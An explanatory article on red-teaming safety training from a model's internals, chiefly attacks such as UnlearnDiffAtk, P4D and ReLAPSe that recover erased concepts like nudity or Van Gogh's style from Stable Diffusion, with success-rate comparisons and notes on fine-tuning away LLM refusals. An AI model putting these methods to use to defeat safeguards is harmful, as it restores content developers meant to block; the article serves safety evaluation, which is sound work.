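# Finding the gaps in a model's safety training from its own internals

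## What safety training leaves inside a model

Safety training aims to make an AI model refuse to produce harmful output, or unable to produce it. Developers usually apply it late, after the model has learned from a huge collection of text or images that includes plenty they don't want it to reproduce. Testers check whether the training worked by red-teaming, which means deliberately searching for inputs that make the model misbehave. Most red-teamers work from outside the model, typing prompts and reading the responses. A tester who can look inside the model has more information to use. An attack that uses information from the target model itself (its weights, activations, gradients or own judgements) is called a self-derived attack.

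Whether such attacks are a better safety test depends on what safety training changes inside a model.

### How image and language models work

A diffusion model makes pictures by removing noise. Lai, Song and colleagues (2025), in *The Principles of Diffusion Models*, describe the basic recipe: a fixed process gradually turns data into noise, and the model learns to run the other way. During training, the program takes a captioned picture, adds a random amount of noise and feeds the result to a neural network along with the caption. The network has to predict the noise that went in. Stable Diffusion, an openly released text-to-image model, does this on a compressed version of the picture called a latent. Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues (2023), in *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, write the quantity that training minimises as

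$$\mathbb{E}\left[\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, c, t)\rVert^2\right]$$

Here $\epsilon$ is the noise the program added, $z_t$ is the noisy latent at noise level $t$, $c$ is the caption, and $\epsilon_\theta$ is the prediction of a network with weights $\theta$. The squared difference between $\epsilon$ and $\epsilon_\theta$ is the denoising error.

To make a new picture, the program starts from pure noise, removes a little of what the network predicts, and repeats, often some fifty times. The prompt enters through a text encoder, which turns words into vectors, and through the network's cross-attention layers, which feed those vectors into the emerging image. A further trick, classifier-free guidance, strengthens the prompt's effect. The network predicts the noise once with the prompt and once without, and the program exaggerates the difference:

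$$\tilde\epsilon = \epsilon_\theta(z_t,t) + \alpha\left[\epsilon_\theta(z_t,c,t) - \epsilon_\theta(z_t,t)\right], \quad \alpha > 1$$

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes how the model turns a prompt into output. The model looks up a vector, called an embedding, for each token and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer adds to the vectors. Its attention block brings in information from earlier positions, and its feed-forward block transforms what has built up at each position. The vector at a given layer and position is called an activation. At the top of the stack, a matrix converts the last activation into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. The program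 uses these probabilities to pick the next token, appends it and runs the model again.

Both kinds of model store everything they learn in their weights, the millions or billions of numbers that training adjusts. Neither contains a list of permitted and forbidden things that a developer could edit.

### Suppression and removal

Refusal training adjusts a language model's weights to make it likely to refuse harmful requests. Developers train on requests paired with refusals, or reward refusals when they occur. Both methods score only the model's output, so a model can score well either by losing the knowledge behind a harmful answer or by keeping it and refusing at the right moments. Refusing presumably takes a much smaller change to the weights. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2023 experiment in which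 fine-tuning, a short bout of further training, undid the refusals of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 with as few as ten examples. Ten examples can't teach a model much, so the knowledge behind its restored answers was almost certainly there already.

Unlearning aims to remove the ability itself from a trained model, so that the model no longer shows a chosen concept or body of knowledge. In image models, researchers also call this concept erasure. The thorough method is to retrain from scratch without the unwanted data, but in *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition*, Goel, Ritter and Gurevych (2026) call this infeasible for large language models. Practical methods instead adjust the trained model's weights, and they come with no formal guarantee.

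Take the painting style of Van Gogh, which Gandikota and colleagues erased from Stable Diffusion. They kept a frozen copy of the model and had it predict the noise twice, with the artist's name in the prompt and with no prompt at all. The difference between the two predictions is the push that the name gives to the picture. Then they trained a second copy towards a new target:

$$\epsilon_\theta(x_t,c,t) \leftarrow \epsilon_{\theta^*}(x_t,t) - \eta\left[\epsilon_{\theta^*}(x_t,c,t) - \epsilon_{\theta^*}(x_t,t)\right]$$

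The starred weights are frozen, $x_t$ is the partly denoised image and $\eta$ sets the strength of the erasure. With $\eta = 1$, the target moves the prediction as far away from the style as the name used to move it towards the style. For art styles, they retrained only the cross-attention layers, which left other painters' styles almost unchanged. They wrote that nobody could bypass the erasure, even with access to the weights.

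Retraining only a diffusion model's cross-attention layers changes how it responds to the name "Van Gogh" but leaves every other layer as it was, including whichever layers produce the swirls. *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* (Lu, Kriplani et al., 2025) tested this method and six others on thirteen concepts, including Van Gogh's style. After cross-attention erasure, an image classifier found the erased concept in 3.6% of pictures generated from ordinary prompts. Textual inversion, which searches for a vector to feed the model in place of a word's usual vector, raised the figure to 65.9%.

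The vector alone evidently doesn't supply the concept, because the same search scored only 0.6% on models that had undergone gradient ascent, which directly trains a model to get worse at the concept. But gradient ascent also weakened unrelated concepts, which the classifier recognised in 52.2% of those models' pictures, compared with 71.3% after cross-attention erasure. Lu and colleagues distinguish guidance-based avoidance, where the model steers away from a concept it can still draw, from destruction-based removal, where the concept itself becomes unlikely. They add that some methods resemble removal under one test and avoidance under another.

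The survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) distinguishes three outcomes of unlearning. In behavioural suppression, the model stops giving the forbidden answers under ordinary prompting. In partial weakening, some of the underlying knowledge is lost. In true forgetting, neither the outputs nor the internals carry any trace of it. The survey classes most gradient-based methods as behavioural suppression and treats true forgetting as an open challenge. Goel and colleagues trained a linear probe, a very simple classifier, to tell from a model's activations whether a text belonged to the data it had supposedly forgotten. The probe succeeded for every major unlearning algorithm they tried, even where the standard output measures suggested that unlearning had worked. This result doesn't on its own show a usable ability, since a model might recognise a passage without being able to recite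 it. However, the models that kept more of this residue were also more vulnerable to known attacks that reconstruct the data. In image classifiers, Jang's *Suppression or Deletion* (2026) found that steering the intermediate layers restored the forgotten class for most of twelve unlearning methods.

Che and colleagues measured how much usable ability remains after unlearning. They applied eight unlearning methods to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, to remove hazardous biology knowledge, and checked the result with multiple-choice questions. The method with the best overall score cut accuracy from 70% to 26%, about what guessing would give. The best prompt attack raised accuracy only to 28%, so a tester who had only prompts would have passed the model. The best attack that altered the model's internals raised it to 66%. Some of the attacks on internals fine-tuned the model on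 biology papers, so a little of the gain may be relearning, but they used at most 128 examples and sixteen training steps, too few for it to relearn much.

### Access, attacks and success rates

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) defines the usual terms for testers' access to a model. Black-box testers see only inputs and outputs, white-box testers can read or change anything inside the model, and grey-box testers have something in between, such as access to token probabilities or some activations. According to *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026), outside evaluators of the leading companies' models often get black-box access, and have days rather than weeks to use it. The evaluators Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute had less than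 a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires "appropriate" access without specifying what that means.

Gradients provide much of the value of white-box access. A gradient gives the direction and rate at which a chosen score changes in response to a small change in an input, an activation or a weight. A tester who wants a better prompt can use a single backward pass through the network to find which small changes would help, instead of relying on trial and error. This works directly on pixels, but text is made of discrete tokens, so the gradient only suggests which token swaps are worth trying.

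An input-space attack changes only the model's input, while a tampering attack changes the model's activations as it runs (a latent attack) or its weights, through fine-tuning or pruning (deleting some of the weights). Embeddings are a borderline case. Che and colleagues count an altered embedding as tampering, which is reasonable because no typed prompt can produce it. By that rule, textual inversion is also tampering. When Lu and colleagues used an attack that produces real tokens, they recovered the concepts from the cross-attention models 21.0% of the time, compared with 65.9% for textual inversion.

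Self-derived attacks use five kinds of information. Only one, the denoising error, is specific to image models. In *To Generate or Not?*, Zhang, Jia and colleagues (2023) used it to build an attack.

| Information | What it offers a tester | Access needed |
|---|---|---|
| Denoising error | A low error on a forbidden picture marks a prompt that fits it | White-box in Zhang and colleagues' set-up |
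| Gradient of an output score | Which changes to the input make a forbidden output likelier | White-box |
| Directions among activations | Where refused and answered requests differ inside the model (the refusal direction) | Grey-box to read, white-box to alter |
| The model's stated judgement | Its own account of where it is likely to fail | Black-box |
| Response to changed activations or weights | How readily a suppressed ability returns | White-box, or a service that allows fine-tuning |

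The model's stated judgement is the odd one out, since anybody who can send a prompt can ask for it.

Testers usually report the outcome as an attack success rate, which is the share of attempts, prompts or tasks on which an attack produces the forbidden behaviour, as scored by a stated judge. The judge may be a person, a classifier or another language model, and the choice can change the rate substantially. Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, gave the same 520 answers from one attacked model to eight automated judges. The rate was 1.9% under the strictest judge and 7.7% under the loosest. Those two judges also disagreed about which of two models was safer, while a human annotator found little difference between the models. The rate also depends on how tries are counted, and Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid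 measurement*, warn against comparing a rate from single tries with one that takes the best of many.

### What a test can establish

One working input is enough to prove that the model has a weakness, but a failed search doesn't prove that it has none, because the search may have been too weak. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows $10^{100}$ different prompts of exactly twenty tokens, too many for anyone to try. Casper and colleagues conclude that a finite number of queries can't guarantee anything about a black-box system without further assumptions, and *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) derives formulas for how much one such test can show when failures are rare.

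The central question about self-derived attacks is what we can conclude when they fail. If a tester searches hard using a model's internals and finds nothing, does that justify a stronger claim about the worst anyone could get out of the model than the same effort from outside would?

People use "guarantee" for three different things. The first is a lower bound on vulnerability, which a successful attack establishes. If an attack restores a forbidden ability on 30% of tasks, the worst case is at least 30% and may be far higher. This bound is as reliable as the judge that scores the attack, but it can only show that a model is unsafe.

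A conservative estimate is a measurement that usually exceeds the success rate of the attacks of concern, but isn't proven to always do so. Che and colleagues compare it to designing a building for several times its expected load. On 65 versions of their unlearned model, the better of two fine-tuning attacks matched or beat the best of five prompt attacks 64 times. It matched or beat a private attack from the UK AI Security Institute, which most of the team couldn't see, 60 times. This is a good record, but all 65 versions come from one fairly small model, and the five exceptions show that a prompt attack can still exceed the estimate.

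A mathematical certificate is a proof that no input in a precisely described set produces the forbidden behaviour. It covers untried inputs within that set but nothing outside it. Sampling can't supply such a proof without further assumptions, so somebody has to reason about the computation itself. Casper and colleagues suggest that working out what a network's internal mechanisms do could make this possible, but the thorough analyses they cite deal with simple tasks, and they call scaling them up an open challenge. Retraining from scratch after deleting documents proves only that those documents had no influence on the new model, which may still piece the same knowledge together from the remaining ones.

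## The classifier hidden in an image generator

UnlearnDiffAtk is the standard early example of a self-derived attack on an image model. Zhang and colleagues released it in October 2023 to attack versions of Stable Diffusion 1.4 that had had concepts erased. Researchers still use it. *Concept Acupuncturist* (2026), which proposes a new erasure method, uses UnlearnDiffAtk prompts as one of its robustness tests. The attack is unusually easy to reason about because its search minimises the same denoising error that the model's developers minimised in training.

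It builds on a discovery from earlier in 2023, that a network trained only to draw pictures can also label them.

### How a denoiser labels a picture

A caption that fits a picture should help a network tell the picture apart from noise added to it. *Your Diffusion Model is Secretly a Zero-Shot Classifier* (Li, Prabhudesai and colleagues, 2023) uses this idea to build a "diffusion classifier", which needs no further training. The method adds noise to a picture and has the network predict that noise once for each candidate caption. It repeats this with many noise samples, then picks the caption with the lowest average error.

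The justification comes from Bayes' rule. For a picture $x$ and candidate captions $c_1, c_2, \ldots$, the rule gives the probability that caption $c_i$ is the right one:

$$p_\theta(c_i\mid x)=\frac{p(c_i)\,p_\theta(x\mid c_i)}{\sum_j p(c_j)\,p_\theta(x\mid c_j)}$$

If all the captions are equally likely beforehand, the $p(c)$ terms cancel. What remains is $p_\theta(x\mid c)$, the probability that the model would produce this picture from that caption. Nobody can compute this directly, because a great many denoising paths end in the same picture. Li and colleagues substitute the evidence lower bound, a quantity that never exceeds the logarithm of the true probability. For a diffusion model, the bound works out as minus a weighted sum of denoising errors, plus a constant that is the same for every caption and a small term that they drop. They also drop the weights. Writing $L_\theta(x,c)$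 for the average denoising error on picture $x$ with caption $c$, this gives

$$L_\theta(x,c)=\mathbb{E}_{t,\epsilon}\left[\lVert\epsilon-\epsilon_\theta(x_t,c,t)\rVert^2\right],\qquad p_\theta(c_i\mid x)\approx\frac{e^{-L_\theta(x,c_i)}}{\sum_j e^{-L_\theta(x,c_j)}}$$

Without its weights, the sum is no longer the theoretical bound, so the "probability" is really a score. On a diffusion model trained on the ImageNet photo collection, this plain average was more accurate, labelling 77.5% of pictures correctly compared with 71.6% for the properly weighted bound.

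Suppose we have a photo of a Great Pyrenees and two captions, one naming that breed and one naming the Samoyed, which is also a large white dog. Li and colleagues use this pair, but the numbers here are invented to keep the arithmetic easy.

| Noise sample | Error with "Great Pyrenees" | Error with "Samoyed" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 8.0 | 9.1 | 1.1 |
| Second | 12.0 | 12.9 | 0.9 |
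| Average | 10.0 | 11.0 | 1.0 |

The score for "Great Pyrenees" is $e^{-10}/(e^{-10}+e^{-11}) = 1/(1+e^{-1})$, or about 0.73. Adding 90 to every error would leave it at 0.73, since the score depends only on the difference between the captions' errors. Every caption must be tested on the same noise because, as the table shows, the errors vary far more between noise samples than between captions. A program that tried "Samoyed" on the first sample and "Great Pyrenees" on the second would compare 9.1 with 12.0 and choose the wrong breed. Li and colleagues saw the same pattern in real errors, which varied widely between noise samples while the gap between the breeds stayed fairly steady.

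The classifier is good, but its accuracy varies with the subject. Using Stable Diffusion 2.0, it named the right breed for 87.3% of pictures in a standard set of pet photos. A small version of CLIP, a network trained specifically to match pictures with text, scored 85.4%, and a much larger version scored 94.6%. The diffusion classifier scored only 26.4% on aircraft types. *How Do Diffusion Classifiers Decide?* (2026) noted that accuracy depends on the kind of picture and the noise level, and that researchers have mostly measured accuracy and left bias unexamined. A safety test that relies on this classifier could therefore have unknown blind spots.

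Classifying this way is also slow, because every caption needs many noise predictions. A single ImageNet picture, with a thousand possible labels, took about a thousand seconds. Li and colleagues suggested speeding up labelling by using gradients to search directly for the caption that makes the picture most probable. The same search becomes an attack when someone runs it on a model that is supposed to have forgotten something.

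### From labelling to attack

Zhang and colleagues' main target was ESD, short for Erased Stable Diffusion, the method that Gandikota and colleagues used to erase Van Gogh's style. Behind its training rule lies the same implicit classifier. With $\theta_0$ for the original weights and $\theta_e$ for the erased ones, Gandikota and colleagues wanted a model satisfying

$$P_{\theta_e}(x)\propto\frac{P_{\theta_0}(x)}{P_{\theta_0}(c\mid x)^{\eta}}$$

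The denominator is the original model's estimate of the probability that picture $x$ shows concept $c$. The higher the probability the original model assigns to a picture being a Van Gogh, the less often the erased model should produce it. For nudity, Gandikota and colleagues retrained the layers outside cross-attention so that the erasure would also hold for prompts that never mention nudity. On 4,703 prompts known to produce inappropriate pictures, the number of pictures with exposed body parts fell from 796 to 134. Stable Diffusion 2.0, which its developers had retrained from scratch on filtered pictures, produced 417 such pictures.

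In practice, the erasure training uses a short description of the concept, such as the single word "nudity". A search can test whether the effect carries over to every other prompt that might produce the same picture.

Zhang and colleagues start with a target picture $x_{\text{tgt}}$ that shows the erased concept. They look for a prompt $c'$ that the erased model, used as a classifier, would pick as the label for it. Dividing the top and bottom of the classifier formula by $e^{-L(c')}$ puts the score in a form that contains only differences between errors:

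$$p_{\theta_e}(c'\mid x_{\text{tgt}})\approx\frac{1}{\sum_j \exp\left[L(c')-L(c_j)\right]}$$

Here $L(c)$ is the erased model's average denoising error on the target picture with prompt $c$. To make the score large, the search has to make the sum in the denominator small. That sum looks hard to compute, because each rival prompt $c_j$ needs its own long run of noise predictions, and it isn't obvious which rivals to include.

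Zhang and colleagues get rid of the rivals with a convexity argument. The exponential function curves upwards, so the exponential of an average is never more than the average of the exponentials (Jensen's inequality). Write $a$ for $L(c')$ and $b$ for $L(c_j)$. Since $a-b$ is the average of $2a$ and $-2b$,

$$e^{a-b}\le\tfrac12 e^{2a}+\tfrac12 e^{-2b}$$

The search can't affect the second term, which depends only on the rival. The first term shrinks whenever $a$ shrinks. Making the bound as small as possible therefore comes down to

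$$\min_{c'}\;\mathbb{E}_{t,\epsilon}\left[\lVert\epsilon-\epsilon_{\theta_e}(x_{\text{tgt},t},c',t)\rVert^2\right]$$

Minimising an upper bound doesn't always minimise the quantity it bounds, but Zhang and colleagues show that it does when there is only one rival. The same is true for any number of rivals, provided they stay fixed, because the sum equals $1+e^{a}\sum_j e^{-b_j}$, with $j$ running over the rivals, and falls exactly when $a$ falls. In the dog example, suppose the rival's error is 11 and the search lowers the error of its own prompt from 12 to 10. The score rises from 0.27 to 0.73, and a better choice of rival would not have changed the direction of the search.

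So the classifier motivates the attack but isn't part of the objective that the attack optimizes. That objective is the one used to train the model, except that the attack adjusts the caption instead of the weights. The picture stays fixed, as it does in training.

To search over prompts, the program adds a few tokens to an ordinary prompt and leaves the rest unchanged. It treats the added tokens as adjustable vectors, moves them in the direction that lowers the error, and then replaces each vector with that of a real token. A user could type the resulting prompt, so UnlearnDiffAtk is an input-space attack, even though finding the tokens requires white-box access.

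A prompt with a low denoising error may still not produce a forbidden picture, because the search scores how well the prompt helps the model clean up an existing picture, while a user starts from pure noise. Zhang and colleagues therefore generate a new picture from each prompt and have a separate image classifier check it.

### P4D and the original model

A month earlier, Chin, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Prompting4Debugging*, had released a similar attack called P4D. It needs the original, unerased model as a guide. The original model first draws a forbidden picture from an ordinary prompt $c$. The program adds noise to that picture to get $z_t$, and then searches for a new prompt $c'$ that makes the erased model predict the same noise as the original one:

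$$\min_{c'}\;\lVert\epsilon_{\theta_0}(z_t,c,t)-\epsilon_{\theta_e}(z_t,c',t)\rVert^2$$

UnlearnDiffAtk chooses $c'$ so that the erased model's prediction matches the noise that the program actually added. P4D chooses $c'$ so that it matches the original model's prediction of that noise. An ideal original model would predict the average of all the noise that could have led to $z_t$, given the prompt. Averaged over many pictures drawn from that prompt, the two errors would then differ only by a constant, so the same $c'$ would minimise both. On a single picture, the best $c'$ can differ between the two methods, because the real noise also reflects details that no prompt could predict.

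Unlike UnlearnDiffAtk, P4D has to run the original model as well as the erased one. In tests by Zhang and colleagues on one graphics card, UnlearnDiffAtk took 26.29 minutes per prompt on the nudity, violence and illegal-activity prompts, compared with 34.70 for P4D. That is about a quarter less, but the 142 nudity prompts would still take about 62 hours. The developer of an erased model has the original, and Stable Diffusion's original weights are public, but an outside auditor who receives only the finished product may not have access to the original model.

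It is unclear which objective works better, because the two papers rank them in opposite orders. Chin and colleagues included a baseline that matches the erased model's prediction to the real noise, which is essentially UnlearnDiffAtk's objective. Against ESD, this baseline found working nudity prompts in 26.59% of cases, compared with 47.19% and 50.65% for the two versions of P4D. Zhang and colleagues, testing the same erasure method, reported 76.05% for UnlearnDiffAtk and 69.71% for P4D. The set-ups differ in several ways. Chin and colleagues counted only prompts that were harmless before the attack, generated three images per prompt and counted a success if any of them was unsafe. Their baseline also seems to have written prompts from scratch, whereas UnlearnDiffAtk keeps the original wording, which already points towards the forbidden content.

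*Rethinking the Vulnerability of Concept Erasure and a New Method* (2025) later re-tested both attacks on ESD with Van Gogh's style erased. UnlearnDiffAtk got only 5.4% and P4D 6.6%, compared with 3.4% for prompts with no attack and 64.0% for the paper's own search. In each of the three papers, the paper's own method did best. People tune the method they know best, which could explain this without any misconduct, so a low rate from one search may reflect the search and its settings more than the model.

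Chin and colleagues also found a defence that weakened the search itself. Safe Latent Diffusion leaves a model's weights unchanged and steers each picture away from unsafe content during generation. With this steering on during the search, one version of P4D beat the defence on 25.67% of nudity prompts. With it off for the search and back on for the final test, the same version succeeded on 40.98%, because the steering had been hiding useful gradients. A tester with white-box access can check for this problem by disabling parts of the defence, but one who only ran the search on the complete system would have reported the lower number.

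### What the success rates count

For their main experiments, Zhang and colleagues took erased models that other researchers had designed for three kinds of target: harmful concepts, one painting style, and four kinds of object. They kept each prompt's original random seed and guidance strength, so that only the added tokens changed. The results for ESD were:

| What ESD was meant to block | Prompts | No attack | P4D | UnlearnDiffAtk |
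|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nudity | 142 | 20.42% | 69.71% | 76.05% |
| Violence | 756 | 27.12% | 80.56% | 80.82% |
| Illegal activity | 727 | 30.99% | 85.83% | 85.01% |
| Van Gogh's style, top-1 | 50 | 2% | 30% | 32% |
| Van Gogh's style, top-3 | 50 | 16% | 78% | 76% |
| Church | 50 | 14% | 56% | 60% |
| Parachute | 50 | 4% | 48% | 54% |
| Tench (a fish) | 50 | 2% | 28% | 36% |
| Garbage truck | 50 | 2% | 20% | 24% |

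The rates in the last two columns include prompts that already worked without any attack. For nudity, 29 of the 142 prompts got past ESD unaltered. UnlearnDiffAtk brought the total to 108, so the attack added 79, or 70% of the 113 that ESD had blocked. P4D added 62% of those 113.

This distinction matters much more for other erasure methods. Forget-Me-Not, which also fine-tunes the model, let through 88.03% of the nudity prompts with no attack, so the 97.89% that both attacks reached against it mostly reflects how little it had erased.

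ESD's results on objects follow the same pattern. Gandikota and colleagues reported that ESD sometimes removes only an object's most distinctive features, such as the crosses on churches or the ribs of parachutes. When the model was plainly asked for a church after erasure, an image classifier still recognised one in 54.2% of the pictures. The figure was 23.8% for parachutes and about 10% for the tench and the garbage truck. Churches and parachutes are the two objects that UnlearnDiffAtk recovered most often. The attack seems to do best where the erasure was incomplete, although four objects are too few to establish this.

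Automatic classifiers did all the scoring. NudeNet, which detects nudity, scored one set of pictures, and other networks scored violence, objects and painting styles. Gandikota and colleagues checked NudeNet's output by hand and found that it raised too many false alarms for one type of body part. Style is even harder to score. When 13 people in the same study rated how likely it was that a picture came from a given artist, genuine works averaged only 3.85 out of 5, and AI imitations made without erasure averaged 3.21.

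This helps to explain the two rows for Van Gogh. The style classifier chooses among 129 styles. Under the top-1 rule, a picture counts only if Van Gogh is the classifier's first choice, and the attack raises ESD's rate from 2% to 32%. Under the top-3 rule, second and third place also count, and the rate rises from 16% to 76%. Zhang and colleagues prefer the looser rule because the classifier doesn't rank Van Gogh first for some pictures that look to them like his work. They report ESD's top-3 rate as above 80% in the text but 76% in the table. The attack works under either rule, but the estimate of how much of the style came back depends on which is used.

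The two attacks scored similarly. Of the 25 comparisons that Zhang and colleagues' results allow across all the erased models, UnlearnDiffAtk scored higher in 13 and P4D in 7, with 5 ties. P4D did better on illegal activity for two of the three models, on the top-3 measure for ESD, and on the top-1 measure for a model erased with unified concept editing (98% against 94%). Many of these gaps are tiny, since with 50 prompts the difference between 32% and 30% is a single prompt.

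Even on nudity, where UnlearnDiffAtk has its clearest lead over P4D, the lead is only four prompts out of 142 (76.05% against 73.24%) when each attack uses its best number of added tokens. Zhang and colleagues tested several numbers, and the one used in the main comparison was the best for UnlearnDiffAtk and nearly the worst for P4D. The main reasons to prefer UnlearnDiffAtk are that it takes less time and needs one fewer model. There is only weak support for preferring it because it breaks more prompts.

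### How much of the attack comes from the model

Zhang and colleagues describe their attack as free of auxiliary models, and its search does run only the erased model. But the search needs a target picture, which the erased model can't be relied on to supply. By default, they took their target pictures from the unerased Stable Diffusion 1.4, the same model that P4D uses as its guide.

To test whether the attack relied on traces of the original model in the target picture, they tried pictures from Stable Diffusion 2.1, a later version with different training. The success rate on nudity fell from 76.05% to 73.94%, a loss of three prompts. For Van Gogh's style it rose slightly, from 32% to 34% on the top-1 measure and from 76% to 82% on top-3. They also show examples that start from pictures found on the internet. The attack evidently doesn't depend on such traces, and any reasonable picture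 of the concept will do.

UnlearnDiffAtk is therefore only partly self-derived. The tester supplies a picture that defines what to look for, and the erased model's gradients are used to find words that produce it. Pictures of nudity or a famous painter's work are easy to find, but the test only covers concepts that the tester has thought of and can illustrate. If it finds no prompt that recovers Van Gogh's style, another painter's style may still have survived.

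A control experiment in the appendix shows more directly how much the gradients help. Zhang and colleagues added random tokens to the nudity prompts and allowed as many tries as their search has steps. The random tokens got past ESD on 57.75% of prompts, where a prompt presumably counted as broken if any try worked. ESD failed on 29 unaltered prompts, 82 with random tokens and 108 with UnlearnDiffAtk. So someone who knew nothing about the model's internals could have achieved about two-thirds of the attack's gain just by submitting prompts and looking at the pictures.

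The gradients still found 26 more prompts, which raises the lower bound on ESD's vulnerability. But a patient tester without access to the model's internals would already have learned the main point, that the erasure doesn't hold. Chin and colleagues' random baselines did much worse against ESD, at 0.95% and 14.13%, perhaps because they tried only one random variant of each prompt instead of many.

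Zhang and colleagues also tried changing only the random seed and report 14.01% success, which is lower than the 20.42% for no attack. The comparison is misleading because the 14.01% is the average success of a single try, not the share of prompts that fail at least once. Chouldechova and colleagues warn against mixing these two measures.

### Later use as a benchmark

UnlearnDiffAtk soon became a benchmark for new erasure methods. *Co-occurring Associated REtained concepts in Diffusion Unlearning* (2026) uses it as one of three standard attacks, but on 95 nudity prompts selected by a different rule, so its rates aren't directly comparable to those for the original 142 prompts.

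Some developers have trained against this kind of attack. AdvUnlearn, for example, includes adversarial prompts in the erasure training. Reports differ on how well this works. *Image Can Bring Your Memory Back* (2025) found that existing attacks, including UnlearnDiffAtk, succeeded much less often against AdvUnlearn and a similar method, but *AEGIS* (2026) concludes that AdvUnlearn fails to defend against UnlearnDiffAtk. Both can be right, because a defence may greatly reduce the success rate and still let some attacks through.

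Stronger attacks than UnlearnDiffAtk also exist, so a model that withstands it has only been shown to resist one search of moderate strength. *Image Can Bring Your Memory Back* introduces an attack that gives the model a picture along with the text. It beat UnlearnDiffAtk on all four of the paper's tasks, by average margins of 0.2 to 37.2 percentage points. Other researchers have since used reinforcement learning for the search or altered the starting noise instead of the prompt.

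When testers apply the benchmark, the method is self-derived only if they run the search afresh on each model. Reusing prompts found on another model takes much less effort and can work. Chin and colleagues took P4D prompts that had bypassed the safeguards of four openly available systems and tried them on commercial image generators as these stood in early 2024. The prompts produced nudity in 30.70% of cases on Midjourney and 8.77% on OpenAI's DALL·E 3.

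However, reused prompts are a weak test of safety. Zhang and colleagues took the nudity prompts they had found on ESD and tried them on Forget-Me-Not, built on the same version of Stable Diffusion. The reused prompts worked 81.69% of the time, less often than the original prompts with no added tokens (88.03%) or prompts from a fresh search on Forget-Me-Not (97.89%). On a Forget-Me-Not model built on Stable Diffusion 2.0, the reused prompts worked 39.44% of the time.

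*Concept Acupuncturist* likewise notes that UnlearnDiffAtk prompts transfer poorly between underlying models. In its tests, attacks succeeded far less often against several newer erasure methods than against ESD. The most robust method was ConceptPrune, which sets the neurons tied to a concept to zero. Where these success rates come from prompts found on other models, a search using the new model's own gradients might do much better.

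## Whether erased concepts are still there

If a prompt makes an image model produce Van Gogh's style after that style was erased, the erasure has failed for anyone who can type the prompt. This doesn't show that the style was in the model all along. The prompt may use a route to the style that the erasure missed, or it may describe the style so fully that the model can assemble it from other concepts it learned. By 2026 researchers had several ways of bringing erased concepts back, and some give much better evidence than others that the concept survived.

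### A language model that writes the prompts

UnlearnDiffAtk and P4D adjust a few tokens at a time. In February 2026, Kolton, Marzol and colleagues (2026), in *ReLAPSe*, instead trained a language model to write whole prompts. The program starts from a picture of the erased concept and the prompt that first produced it. The language model, a small version of Alibaba's Qwen, proposes eight rewrites. The program adds noise to the picture and measures how much each rewrite $y$ helps the erased model predict that noise, compared with an empty prompt $\emptyset$:

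$$R(y)=\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}\left[\lVert\epsilon-\epsilon_\theta(x_{t_k},t_k,\emptyset)\rVert^2-\lVert\epsilon-\epsilon_\theta(x_{t_k},t_k,y)\rVert^2\right]$$

The sum runs over $K$ noise levels. If the average error is 10.0 with the empty prompt and 9.4 with a rewrite, the reward for the rewrite is 0.6. Reinforcement learning then makes the language model more likely to write prompts like those that scored above the average of their group of eight.

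The first term in the brackets is the same for every rewrite, so the best prompt is the one with the lowest denoising error, as in UnlearnDiffAtk. The two methods differ only in how they search for it. ReLAPSe uses the erased model's noise predictions but not its gradients, so grey-box access would be enough.

There are two versions. ReLAPSe-S trains afresh on each picture and stops once a prompt works. ReLAPSe-M trains one language model on all the pictures of a concept, after which it can write prompts without further search. The success rates on nudity were:

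| Erasure method | No attack | UnlearnDiffAtk | ReLAPSe-M | ReLAPSe-S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 20.42% | 73.24% | 95.77% | 100% |
| Forget-Me-Not | 88.03% | 97.89% | 90.85% | 100% |
| SPM | 54.93% | 91.55% | 87.32% | 100% |
| Unified concept editing | 21.83% | 79.58% | 50.00% | 98.59% |
| EraseDiff | 0% | 2.10% | 0% | 19.01% |
| SalUn | 1.41% | 18.31% | 7.04% | 58.45% |
| ScissorHands | 0% | 6.34% | 4.93% | 62.68% |
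| AdvUnlearn | 7.70% | 21.83% | 84.51% | 93.66% |

ReLAPSe-S did best everywhere, but it had many tries. It could run for a thousand steps on a single picture, and it succeeded if any one of several sampled prompts worked. Random tokens had already achieved two-thirds of UnlearnDiffAtk's gain on ESD, so the natural comparison would be the same language model without the training, given as many tries. The main results compare ReLAPSe only with other attacks, using figures from earlier papers, so they don't show how much the reward signal contributed.

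Kolton and colleagues list transfer between erased models among their contributions, but none of their main results comes from a language model trained against one erasure method and then used on another. ReLAPSe-M shows that one language model can handle many pictures of a concept, although these seem to be the same pictures it trained on. It still did worse than UnlearnDiffAtk on six of the eight erased models.

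### Other ways back to a concept

Concept inversion applies textual inversion, which searches for a new word vector, to a model that has had a concept erased. *Circumventing Concept Erasure Methods For Text-to-Image Generative Models* (Pham, Marshall and colleagues, 2023) assumes an attacker who can read the model's weights but not change them, and who has some example pictures of the concept. The attacker uses gradients of the denoising error to adjust the vector until it helps the model remove noise from those pictures.

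Ring-A-Bell, which Tsai and colleagues released in 2023, searches for prompts that bring back an erased concept without using the erased model. It runs pairs of texts, with and without the concept, through a separate text encoder and averages the differences between their embeddings. It then adds this average to another prompt's embedding and looks for real tokens that come close to the result. In one of ReLAPSe's comparisons, Ring-A-Bell produced nudity from ESD 49.2% of the time but from AdvUnlearn only 2.8%, less than the 21.1% for unaltered prompts. AdvUnlearn retrains the text encoder, so a direction calculated with the standard encoder may no longer represent the same concept in the retrained one.

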